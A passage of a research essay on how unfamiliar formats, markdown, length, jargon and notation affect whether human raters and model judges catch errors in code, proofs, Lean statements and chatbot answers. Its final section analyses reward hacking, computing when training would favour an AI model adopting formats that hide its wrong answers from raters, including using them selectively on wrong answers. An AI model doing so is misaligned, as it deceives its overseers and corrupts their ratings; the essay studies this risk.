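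Reviewers' comments on real projects follow a similar pattern. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after controlling for the size of the change and the number of people commenting. *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), a Shape of Code blog post on the same data, puts the decline at around 16% per file.

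The effect on bugs in real projects looks much smaller. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) tracked 756,814 files from 330,343 pull requests to see which were later involved in a bug fix. The share rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. More than half of all files were later involved in a fix, so the measure must include many bugs that had little to do with the review. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a fix later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on code that is already troublesome. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of how many errors reviewers found.

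The experiment shows that presentation can change which errors people miss, even when every line of code stays the same. It varied a file's position rather than the familiarity of its format, so reviewers could read the code as easily as before. If attention runs out as a review goes on, an unfamiliar structure near the start could also cause reviewers to miss more errors later, in conventional parts of the code, though Fregnan and colleagues didn't test this.

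### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Reviewers now have much more code to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the shared program) per engineer with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as created by AI.

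The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company handed much of the work to automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

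Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers who made an AI-labelled change were also no more likely to follow it within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but they warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

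Reverts are an especially weak measure of missed errors, because someone has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. If an odd structure hides a bug from reviewers, it may well hide the bug from later maintainers too, and then no one will revert the change.

The share of reverts also has the wrong denominator, because it is a share of all changes, not just the wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are wrong and reviewers miss 3 of them. Later, better tools leave only 5 of 100 changes wrong, but overloaded reviewers still miss 3. Reviewers now miss 60% of the wrong changes instead of 30%, but the company still merges 3 bad changes per 100 and will probably revert about as many as before.

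When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The extra time might mean the code was harder to read, but it could equally reflect a queue or harder tasks.

The pattern is similar outside that company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a share that hardly changed from early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show traces of AI. By June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests that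 used AI and to 46% for the others. Since it fell so much for both, most of the decline can't be due to anything peculiar to the way AI writes code.

Neither study varied the structure of the code while holding the bug fixed, so neither can show whether unfamiliar structure makes reviewers miss more bugs. Wen and colleagues found that a model wrote less readable programs after RLHF, but AI-written code need not be unconventional, and a model trained on a great deal of human code may follow convention more closely than many people do. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help. The experiment found no sign that the AI help made the code harder to maintain, but extending code is a different task from finding bugs in it.

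### What running the code can replace

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer, regardless of how the code looks. If a reviewer tests the conventional loop and the countdown loop on 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 20, both fail. A single test therefore catches an error like this one in either loop, even though someone only reading the code would be more likely to miss it in the unfamiliar one.

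But someone has to choose the test inputs. In Fregnan and colleagues' discount program, tests at membership levels 1, 3 and 5 would all pass, and only a test at level 2 would reveal the wrong boundary. The comment gives the range as 2 to 4, so a tester who knows that programmers often get boundaries wrong would try level 2 without reading the code. When the rule isn't written down, or the code treats some unusual input differently for no stated reason, the tester may have to read the program to know which inputs to try.

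Passing tests is also weak evidence that a program will be easy to change. Rahman and colleagues cite a finding that 75% of the defects found in code review make later work harder without affecting what the program does now. A convoluted structure is a defect of this kind. A rater who only runs tests would give the corrected countdown loop the same mark as the ordinary one, and training on such marks would not discourage the convoluted structure.

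Reviewers also need to read any tests the model wrote. A test that checks whether the total of 5, 7 and 8 is 20 is easy to verify. But if a test calculates its expected total with another copy of the faulty countdown loop, it will pass despite the bug, and the reviewer will still have to read the loop to find the error.

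## Proofs in unfamiliar notation or layout

A test shows what a program does with one input, but a theorem often covers infinitely many cases, so someone has to check the proof. The checker has to confirm that each step follows from what came before, notice any missing steps, and make sure the proof establishes the intended theorem. A new format can make one of these tasks harder and another easier.

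The claim that for all numbers x and y, if x² = xy, then x = y is false, because x = 0 and y = 5 satisfy the first equation but not the second. A proof that divides both sides by x has an invalid step, since x may be zero. If the proof starts with "suppose x is not zero", every step is valid, but the case x = 0 is missing. If the author also adds that condition to the theorem, the proof is complete but proves a different theorem from the one intended.

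### Division by zero without a division sign

In ordinary words, the faulty proof is very short:

> Suppose x² = xy. Divide both sides by x. Then x = y.

The word "divide" will remind many raters to ask whether x could be zero. Here is the same argument in a notation invented for the purpose:

> For any number u, let R(u) be the number that gives u when multiplied by x. Then R(x²) = x and R(xy) = y. Suppose x² = xy. Then R(x²) = R(xy), so x = y.

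R(u) is u divided by x in different notation. When x is 0, every number multiplied by x gives 0, so R(0) has no single value under this definition. With y = 5, the proof makes R(0) equal to both 0 and 5.

A rater who checks the two equations for R will find them correct, since x times x is x² and x times y is xy. The mistake is in the definition, where "the number" implies that there is exactly one. More raters would probably miss it here than in the short version, but research on how people read proofs supports this only indirectly.

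### Where readers look

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students as they judged six short proofs. Three of the proofs had clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was debatable.

| Proof | Mathematicians who accepted it | Students who accepted it |
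|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake: confused algebra | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Clear mistake: argues for the converse of the theorem | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Clear mistake: one false line about prime numbers | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Debatable: clumsy proof by contradiction | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Debatable: takes the main step for granted | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| Debatable: calculus with unstated assumptions | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

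The error in the third proof was the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. Nine is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Across the three clearly flawed proofs, the students missed the error 52% of the time and the mathematicians never missed it. Calculating d′ is impossible because none of the other proofs was uncontroversially correct.

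Students and mathematicians took about the same time overall. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas and mathematicians 45%, but the absolute times on formulas were similar. The mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. They also moved their eyes between lines more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the proof about primes, both groups looked back more often where a line depended on an unstated reason, the mathematicians much more so.

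If raters read as these students did, the R notation would help hide an error in a proof, because it adds formulas that are easy to verify and leaves the mistake in the words. But everyone in the experiment read the same typeset proofs, so the experiment can't show whether different notation would have changed the verdicts. Inglis and Alcock suggest replacing symbols such as "3 | n²" with "3 is a divisor of n²" to direct students' attention to the logic, but they didn't test this.

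Österholm found that undergraduates understood an introduction to group theory, a branch of algebra, better when it was written in words alone than in words and symbols. The study tested comprehension, and the students weren't looking for errors. Healy and Hoyles found that school students expected algebraic arguments to get the best marks from teachers, even when the algebra was nonsense. Similarly, a meaningless equation earned added respect in Eriksson's experiment.

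Readers can also reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw. Weber (2008) describes an experiment in which 13 mathematics students judged a faulty proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two for legitimate mathematical reasons. So 54% of the students missed the error if any rejection counts as catching it, and 85% missed it if only rejections for sound reasons count.

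Telling people to look for mistakes may not change how they read. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences between people's eye movements when they read proofs to check them and when they read to understand them. People may also misdescribe their own reading. Some mathematicians have told researchers that they skim a proof before checking it line by line, but mathematicians in the 2012 experiment typically didn't look at the last line until about halfway through their reading time. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) found no sign of skimming when mathematicians read research papers either. A developer who wants to know how raters check unfamiliar answers should probably watch them do it as well as ask them.

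### Disagreement among experts

Measuring how often raters miss errors requires an agreed list of errors, which isn't always available even for elementary proofs. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

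This study didn't compare notations or layouts. The disagreement may come from errors that some readers overlooked or from different standards about what a proof can leave unsaid. These explanations are hard to tell apart for the proof in the 2012 experiment that took its main step for granted. It went from "n × n is divisible by 3" to "n is divisible by 3" without explanation. That step is true, but it is the theorem the proof was supposed to establish. Five of the 12 mathematicians accepted the proof.

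Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to evaluate five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but agreed about more typical proofs. The arguments differed in substance as well as presentation, so the results don't isolate the effect of format.

*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments that supposedly came from either other mathematicians or students. The arguments stayed the same, but the mathematicians' judgements depended on who they thought the author was. A fair test of an unfamiliar notation would therefore have to keep both the argument and the supposed author the same. Otherwise, raters might trust a proof because its notation looks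 like an expert's.

### A layout designed to expose errors

Some unfamiliar formats may make errors easier to find. In *How to Write a Proof* (1993), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed writing proofs as numbered steps, each with an explicit reason. If a reason needs its own argument, the author writes that argument underneath as further numbered steps. Readers can follow the top level first and then read the steps beneath any step they doubt. *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011) presents a version of the method that ends every proof and subproof with a step marked "Q.E.D.", which stands for the statement to be proved at that level.

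In this layout, the false proof from earlier would look something like this:

> 1. It suffices to assume x² = xy and prove x = y.
>    Reason: this is what the theorem states.
> 2. For every number u, exactly one number gives u when multiplied by x. Call it R(u).
>    Reason: ???
> 3. R(x²) = x and R(xy) = y.
>    Reason: by 2.
> 4. Q.E.D.
>    Reason: by 1, R(x²) = R(xy), so x = y by 3.

The notation is as odd as before, but the assumption in the definition now has its own line, where the author must justify it. No valid justification exists, because step 2 is false when x is zero.

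Lamport's own example is a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's calculus textbook that a function increases on an interval if its derivative is positive throughout. Spivak begins by taking two different points in the interval, although the book's definition allows an interval to contain only one point or none. He also never explains why the last line establishes the theorem. A mathematician can easily supply what is missing, but Spivak was writing for first-year students.

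Even the restructured proof used the Mean Value Theorem, which applies only to continuous functions, without explaining why this function was continuous. Lamport found the omission by imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after every statement. The layout provides a place for each reason, but someone still has to check whether the reason is good enough.

The evidence that structured proofs expose errors comes mostly from Lamport's experience. While preparing a class in the 1970s, he found a mistake in a half-page proof in a well-known topology textbook by John Kelley. Years later, he reread the proof repeatedly without seeing anything wrong, then started rewriting it in structured form and found the mistake within minutes. Lamport and Martín Abadi also rewrote their own conventional proofs for a paper and found serious mistakes in almost all of them, although the theorems were true.

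These cases are striking because the same person had already read the same proof in ordinary prose. But rewriting a proof takes much more effort than reading one, and the authors added detail as they went, so some of the benefit must have come from that work. A mathematician who tried to repeat the Kelley exercise couldn't find the mistake at first, even with a structured proof, and found it only after hours of work, while typing the proof up for someone else to read.

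Readers of structured proofs have given mixed reports. Lamport writes that people who check for errors like such proofs much more than conventional ones, while people who want to skim are less happy with them, partly because the length and the "unfamiliar format" are intimidating. One journal referee called the style of a long, detailed proof "very tedious", but another, who had to check a set of long proofs, found the structure very helpful. None of these reports measures how many errors readers miss.

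In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport counted how often George Bergman, an algebraist who read papers carefully for a reviewing journal, reported mistakes in published mathematics. Bergman reported errors in 28 of his 84 reviews, and incorrect results in 11 of those 28. The figures come from one reviewer in one area, and Lamport had to judge which mistakes were more than misprints. They suggest that errors in conventional proofs often get past authors and referees, but they don't show that structured proofs would do better.

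A model could also fill in the reason for step 2 with something plausible, such as "by the definition of multiplication". A rater in a hurry might take a full column of reasons as a sign of care. A rater who checks each reason would at least know which line to question, whereas the same assumption is easy to miss in the unstructured version.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker verifies every step against the definitions and the rules of logic. It wouldn't accept that R(xy) = y for all x and y, however the author wrote it. Once Lean has accepted a proof, readers don't need to look for invalid or missing steps, even if the layout is ugly. They still need to check that the formal theorem means what its author says it does.

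Fermat's Last Theorem shows how this can go wrong. It says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xᵏ + yᵏ = zᵏ when k is a whole number greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a faulty formal version of it. The code below uses the same faulty statement with different variable names and adds a proof that it is false:

```lean
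import Mathlib

def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k

theorem fermat_was_wrong : ¬ FermatClaim := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The symbol `∀` means "for all" and `¬` means "not". The proof is valid, because `ℕ` includes zero in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But it has no bearing on Fermat's theorem, which concerns positive numbers. Someone who trusted the names `FermatClaim` and `fermat_was_wrong` would think a computer had refuted the theorem. The error disappears if the definition requires x, y and z to be positive.

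According to Xena, any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake in the statement. Other mathematicians might miss it, since many of them start the natural numbers at 1, while Lean starts them at 0. The symbol for the natural numbers looks familiar, so readers may not realize that it has a different meaning here.

Longer statements are harder to check. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains definitions that human experts have checked, but it doesn't yet cover everything. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of all finite groups. To be sure what the formal theorem says, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library.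 The blog's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

According to Xena, the existence of the proof is by far the best evidence that the statement is right, because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false, and Lean doesn't accept proofs of false statements. This reasoning works well for errors that make the statement false, like the one about zero, but less well for errors that make it too weak, because a weaker theorem is usually easier to prove.

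Sometimes the code proves a different result from the one in the title. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could think that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

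A better layout can help readers compare a formal statement with the original. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an online catalogue, puts statements from research papers next to their Lean versions and lets readers trace the definitions. It warns that people still need to verify whether the two match.

### Checking the Yang–Mills theorem

In 2026, a committee of five experts examined a Lean proof, submitted by OpenAI, that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use the theory to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question for such a problem is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

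In a progress report on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal version matched the informal one. Two days later, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the committee would release the Lean version first and leave 1,147 pages of other material for later.

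The committee found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was, as first stated, "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

A simpler example shows how a theorem can be too weak even when the construction behind it is right. Suppose someone claims to have found a prime number above 100 and offers a formal proof that an odd number above 100 exists, using 101 as the example. The proof is valid, but the theorem doesn't establish the claim, because 105 is also an odd number above 100 and isn't prime. An additional proof that 101 is prime would establish the claim.

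In this case, experts noticed that a formal statement was weaker than the announced result, although every step of the proof was correct. But they spent weeks on one famous result and knew the standard definitions well enough to write their own tests. They did not report how often readers miss such mismatches. A rater with a few minutes and little experience of Lean would presumably miss more of them, and might be less inclined to look once the checker had accepted the proof.

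## Formats that human raters and model judges reward

Lean can determine whether a proof is valid regardless of how it looks, but most of what language models write has no such checker. People, model judges and reward models rate those answers instead, and presentation can influence all of them.

A rater who likes a format may judge answers in it more leniently (a shift in the criterion, c) without being worse at spotting their errors (a loss of sensitivity, d′). Most research on format measures which of two answers people or models prefer, without planting an error in either, so it can show which formats they like but not which errors they miss.

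### What people vote for

Much of the evidence on what human raters prefer comes from arenas, websites where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 50,000 such votes for seven features: length, bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people like all of these features except emojis and links. But these comparisons don't adjust for other differences between the answers, and a better model may write answers that are both longer and more accurate.

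Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, tried to separate the effects of format and accuracy in 115,396 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025. A model judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature improved an answer's chances of winning, with accuracy and all other measured features held equal. For a user with average tastes, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time, and one with a table won 54% of the time. An answer one standard deviation easier to read, by a formula based on word and sentence length, won about 53% of the time.

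Accuracy mattered more than any of these, but mostly at the low end of the scale. A perfect answer almost always beat one that scored 0, but it beat an otherwise identical answer that scored 7 only 57% of the time. Based on the combined estimates, a perfect answer would win slightly less than half the time against one that scored 7 but was one standard deviation longer.

Users may think the extra detail is worth a small inaccuracy, or they may not notice the inaccuracy, and the votes don't show which. The accuracy scores are also imperfect, since a second model judge put only about 81% of answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high) as the first. If a format hid an error from both the user and the model judge, the answer would be scored as accurate and its win would be attributed to taste.

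Accuracy also mattered less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tended to win. On prompts one standard deviation above average in this tendency, an inaccuracy hurt an answer only 58% as much as usual. Users may check less when an answer is full of headings and tables, or these prompts may simply include more requests for plans or ideas, where there is less to get wrong.

The averages don't show how much users disagree. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table and 46% dislike emojis, though only 9% prefer shorter answers. A reward model trained on all users' votes would learn their average preference.

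French voters have similar preferences. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes from an arena run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than the other answer had 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. The figures for headings and lists were 9% and 7%. The figure for bold type fell to 11% when the analysis also controlled for length and language, because long answers tend to contain more bold type.

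In the same fuller calculation, the advantage of bold type was 16% when users voted after a single exchange but only 3% when they voted after a longer conversation. Appearance may matter less to people who have spent more time with the answers, but people who continue a conversation may also differ from those who stop. Zilinskas and colleagues also note that better models may format their answers better. They say that only an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed could separate the explanations.

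### The same answer in two formats

Zhang and colleagues tested whether model judges favor features such as lists and bold type. For each feature, they took 200 answers that contained it and made a second version of each with only that feature removed. A judge with no preference would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the feature between 76% of the time (for lists) and 90% (for bold type).

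The other models they tested, mostly reward models, had more varied preferences. Five of the six favoured bold type, four of them at least 95% of the time. But one of those four, FsfairX, chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time, and another, ArmoRM, chose the version with links only 27% of the time. Models trained against different reward models could therefore learn to format their answers differently, even if the same people had supplied the original ratings.

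It takes very little data to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed all the lists from a collection of preference data and trained a reward model on what was left. It chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other didn't. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time. The same share of pairs about bold type raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A few hundred ratings that consistently favoured an unusual notation might have a similar effect, if the reward model could recognise the notation as easily as it recognises a list.

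In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) repeated the matched comparison with five newer model judges. One set of pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple markup that chat programs display as headings, bullet points and bold type. Another set paired an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that added no facts. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the first version named minus the share in which it preferred the second, in percentage points.

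| Model judge | Markdown over plain prose | Padded over concise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68 | −12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +40 | +44 |
| GPT-4o | +10 | −4 |

Two people who judged 30 of the markdown pairs preferred markdown only 57% of the time. On the same pairs, every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. With only 60 human judgements, 57% is compatible with no preference, so this is weak evidence about people. It is fairly good evidence that most of these model judges favoured markdown more than the two people did. When Soumik required the judges to reason step by step before deciding, the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 76 points to 60 and the gap for Claude from 68 to 49. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

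These features are all familiar. Among features tested in matched comparisons, jargon comes closest to an unfamiliar format. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested it by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one trait at a time. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". People judged 100 pairs for each trait, with three judgements per pair.

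The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the pairs that differed in list formatting, but on more than half of those that differed in jargon. They chose the version with jargon much more often than people did.

The training data may explain part of the difference. In a sample of the data used to train these reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. The jargon may not have caused even this slight preference, since an expert answer may use technical terms because the subject needs them. The reward models seem to have turned it into a strong preference. Further training on examples in which the jargon-filled answer lost brought the models closer to people's judgements.

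A reward model can therefore favor hard-to-follow wording even if raters don't much like it. But Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't plant errors in the answers, so their result is about preferences rather than missed errors. Jargon also differs from a new notation because a reader can look up a technical term and then read the sentence as usual.

### Length, references and confidence

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, measured missed errors instead of preferences. They asked 24 people whether each of 15 answers to critical-thinking questions was correct. Every answer had a short analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong without changing the analysis. They later sorted the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long.

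The table gives their estimates with 95% confidence intervals, and a d′ calculated from each pair of estimates.

| Length | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 0.99 |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) | 0.32 |

People missed about 75% of the errors in short answers, 46% in medium ones and 69% in long ones. The approval rate for correct answers varied much less, so length seems to have affected sensitivity more than leniency.

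But the intervals are wide, and those for wrong answers overlap. There were only seven wrong answers in total, so each length group can have contained only a few. Friedman and colleagues also didn't write short, medium and long versions of the same answer, so the groups differ in their questions as well as in length. One or two unusually obvious errors could have produced the whole advantage of medium length. Even the long answers were short for a chatbot, since answers in the arena data that Fradkin and colleagues used averaged about 800 tokens, or several hundred words.

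References and formal structure may also put readers at ease. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three members of their research team assess answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The assessors tended to give higher marks to longer and more formally structured answers with more references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. One question was about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini answered that the charter didn't exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the assessors objected.

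These observations suggest that people can rely on a long list of sources instead of checking them. But the observations come from three people, with no count of the errors missed in each format, and the answers differed in content as well as presentation. Experts may overlook bad references too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to assess answers about their own papers. A list of common types of error appeared to help them notice citation errors they had previously overlooked.

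The evidence on confident wording is mixed. Oliveira and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and colleagues in which people trusted an answer more when it used phrases such as "I am sure" or was longer, even when the longer answers were less accurate. But in the arena votes, assertive wording slightly reduced an answer's chances of winning, to about 49%, and tentative wording reduced them to about 48%. A confident tone may sway people more when they have no second answer to compare. Tone does not always matter. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in how natural or helpful people thought they were, or in how much people preferred them.

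### Model judges that overlook errors

Model judges also miss errors, and the other material on the page can affect how many they miss. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. For example, a number in the abstract might contradict the results, or a sentence might misdescribe a figure. Two openly available models reviewed the papers, sometimes from the text alone and sometimes with the figures. A planted error counted as detected only if the review correctly described where it was and what was wrong.

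| Model and instruction | Errors found, text only | Errors found, with figures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary review | 11% | 6% |
| Pixtral-Large, ordinary review | 18% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, told to verify | 22% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large, told to verify | 25% | 25% |

Overall, the models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check claims against the results, tables and figures. Including the figures lowered detection in three of the four comparisons. It also raised the scores for papers without planted errors, by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of 10 with Qwen2.5-VL and by 0.1 to 0.2 with Pixtral-Large.

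We would expect this combination if figures made a paper look better and its errors harder to find. But figures also add information, which gave the models more to process. A fair test of format would present the same data as a figure in one version and as a table in the other. We also have no false-alarm rates to match the detection rates, so we can't calculate d′ or tell how much of the gain from the instruction to verify came from better discrimination.

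Half of the models' text-only reviews described figures that the models had never received. A judge that writes what reviews usually say, instead of assessing what it received, could miss an error in any format.

The format of the judge's own verdict also matters, because a model may assess the same answer differently on a scale from 1 to 5 than when it has to reply "true" or "false". In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced this inconsistency, in the models they studied, to the last stage of processing, which turns a shared internal judgement into the requested kind of verdict. Researchers testing answer formats therefore need to keep the form of the verdict the same, or they may mistake this inconsistency for an effect of the answer.

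### Familiar formats have the advantage

Most of the features rewarded in these studies are ones that raters see every day, such as bold type, headings and lists. People also slightly favour text that is easier to read. If a model were trained on these preferences alone, its answer to the average-speed problem in prefix notation would probably lose to the same answer in a few bullet points, so the model would learn to use the notation less.

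*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites findings that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and that human raters also favour familiar text in preference data. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a similar tendency for model judges to favour well-known facts over an answer that follows the instruction exactly.

But text that a model can easily predict may still be unfamiliar to a person. A model trained on a lot of Lisp or Lean may easily predict a line that most raters would struggle to read. If a model judge replaced those raters, there could be less pressure to use formats that people know. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared notations that models predict well but raters don't know.

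Some preferences favour material that is harder to check. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested overrated jargon, and the assessors in the study by Oliveira and colleagues gave credit for references they hadn't properly checked. Eriksson's readers rated research more highly when its abstract included a meaningless equation. In each case, the unfamiliar or unchecked part looked like a sign of expertise within an otherwise ordinary text. A model trained on such judgements seems more likely to add technical decoration to normal prose than to use a strange notation throughout.

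All the preference figures are also averages over answers of every quality, so a format could lose votes overall and still gain votes for wrong answers. None of these preference studies tested this by comparing familiar and unfamiliar formats separately for right and wrong answers.

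## How training could favour formats that hide errors

Whether training favours a format that hides errors depends partly on how often the model is wrong. The general problem is reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined for the first time in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It occurs when training to raise an imperfect measure of success lowers the true reward. They call a measure unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and prove that if a model may behave in any way, only trivial measures are unhackable. Ratings can therefore be hacked in principle, but the proof doesn't show whether hacking will occur in a particular training run.

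### The expected reward of a format

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if the rater accepts it and 0 if not. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, a the approval rate for correct answers in a given format, and m the missed-error rate in that format. The expected reward is

p·a + (1 − p)·m

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to study training with an unreliable checker, but defines p as the probability of a wrong answer.

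A switch to an unfamiliar format gains reward on wrong answers, because raters miss more errors, and loses reward on right answers, because raters approve fewer of them. The unfamiliar format earns more when

(1 − p) × (gain in missed-error rate) > p × (loss in approval rate for correct answers)

With the invented rates used earlier, the unfamiliar format raises the missed-error rate from 30% to 50% and lowers the approval rate for correct answers from 90% to 80%. The 20-point gain in approval of wrong answers outweighs the 10-point loss on correct ones only when p, the share of answers that are correct, is below two-thirds.

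| Probability of a right answer | Expected reward, familiar format | Expected reward, unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The training pressure towards formats that hide errors therefore falls on hard tasks. A format that raters merely like would instead raise approval rates for both correct and incorrect outputs, so it would earn more reward at every level of difficulty.

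The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate in both formats. It may be less accurate in a notation it rarely writes, but at these rates that would make little difference. The model earns 0.5 + 0.3p in the unfamiliar format, so if it is right 40% of the time in the familiar format, it could be right only 14% of the time in the unfamiliar one and still earn slightly more there.

It also assumes that the model's format doesn't depend on whether its answer is right. If the model used the unfamiliar format only for wrong answers, its expected reward at p = 0.4 would be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. This policy beats always using the familiar format if the model is ever wrong, so the two-thirds threshold no longer applies. The model could get part of this benefit without detecting which answers are wrong, because training could link the unfamiliar format to any feature that tends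 to go with wrong answers, such as an unusually long problem.

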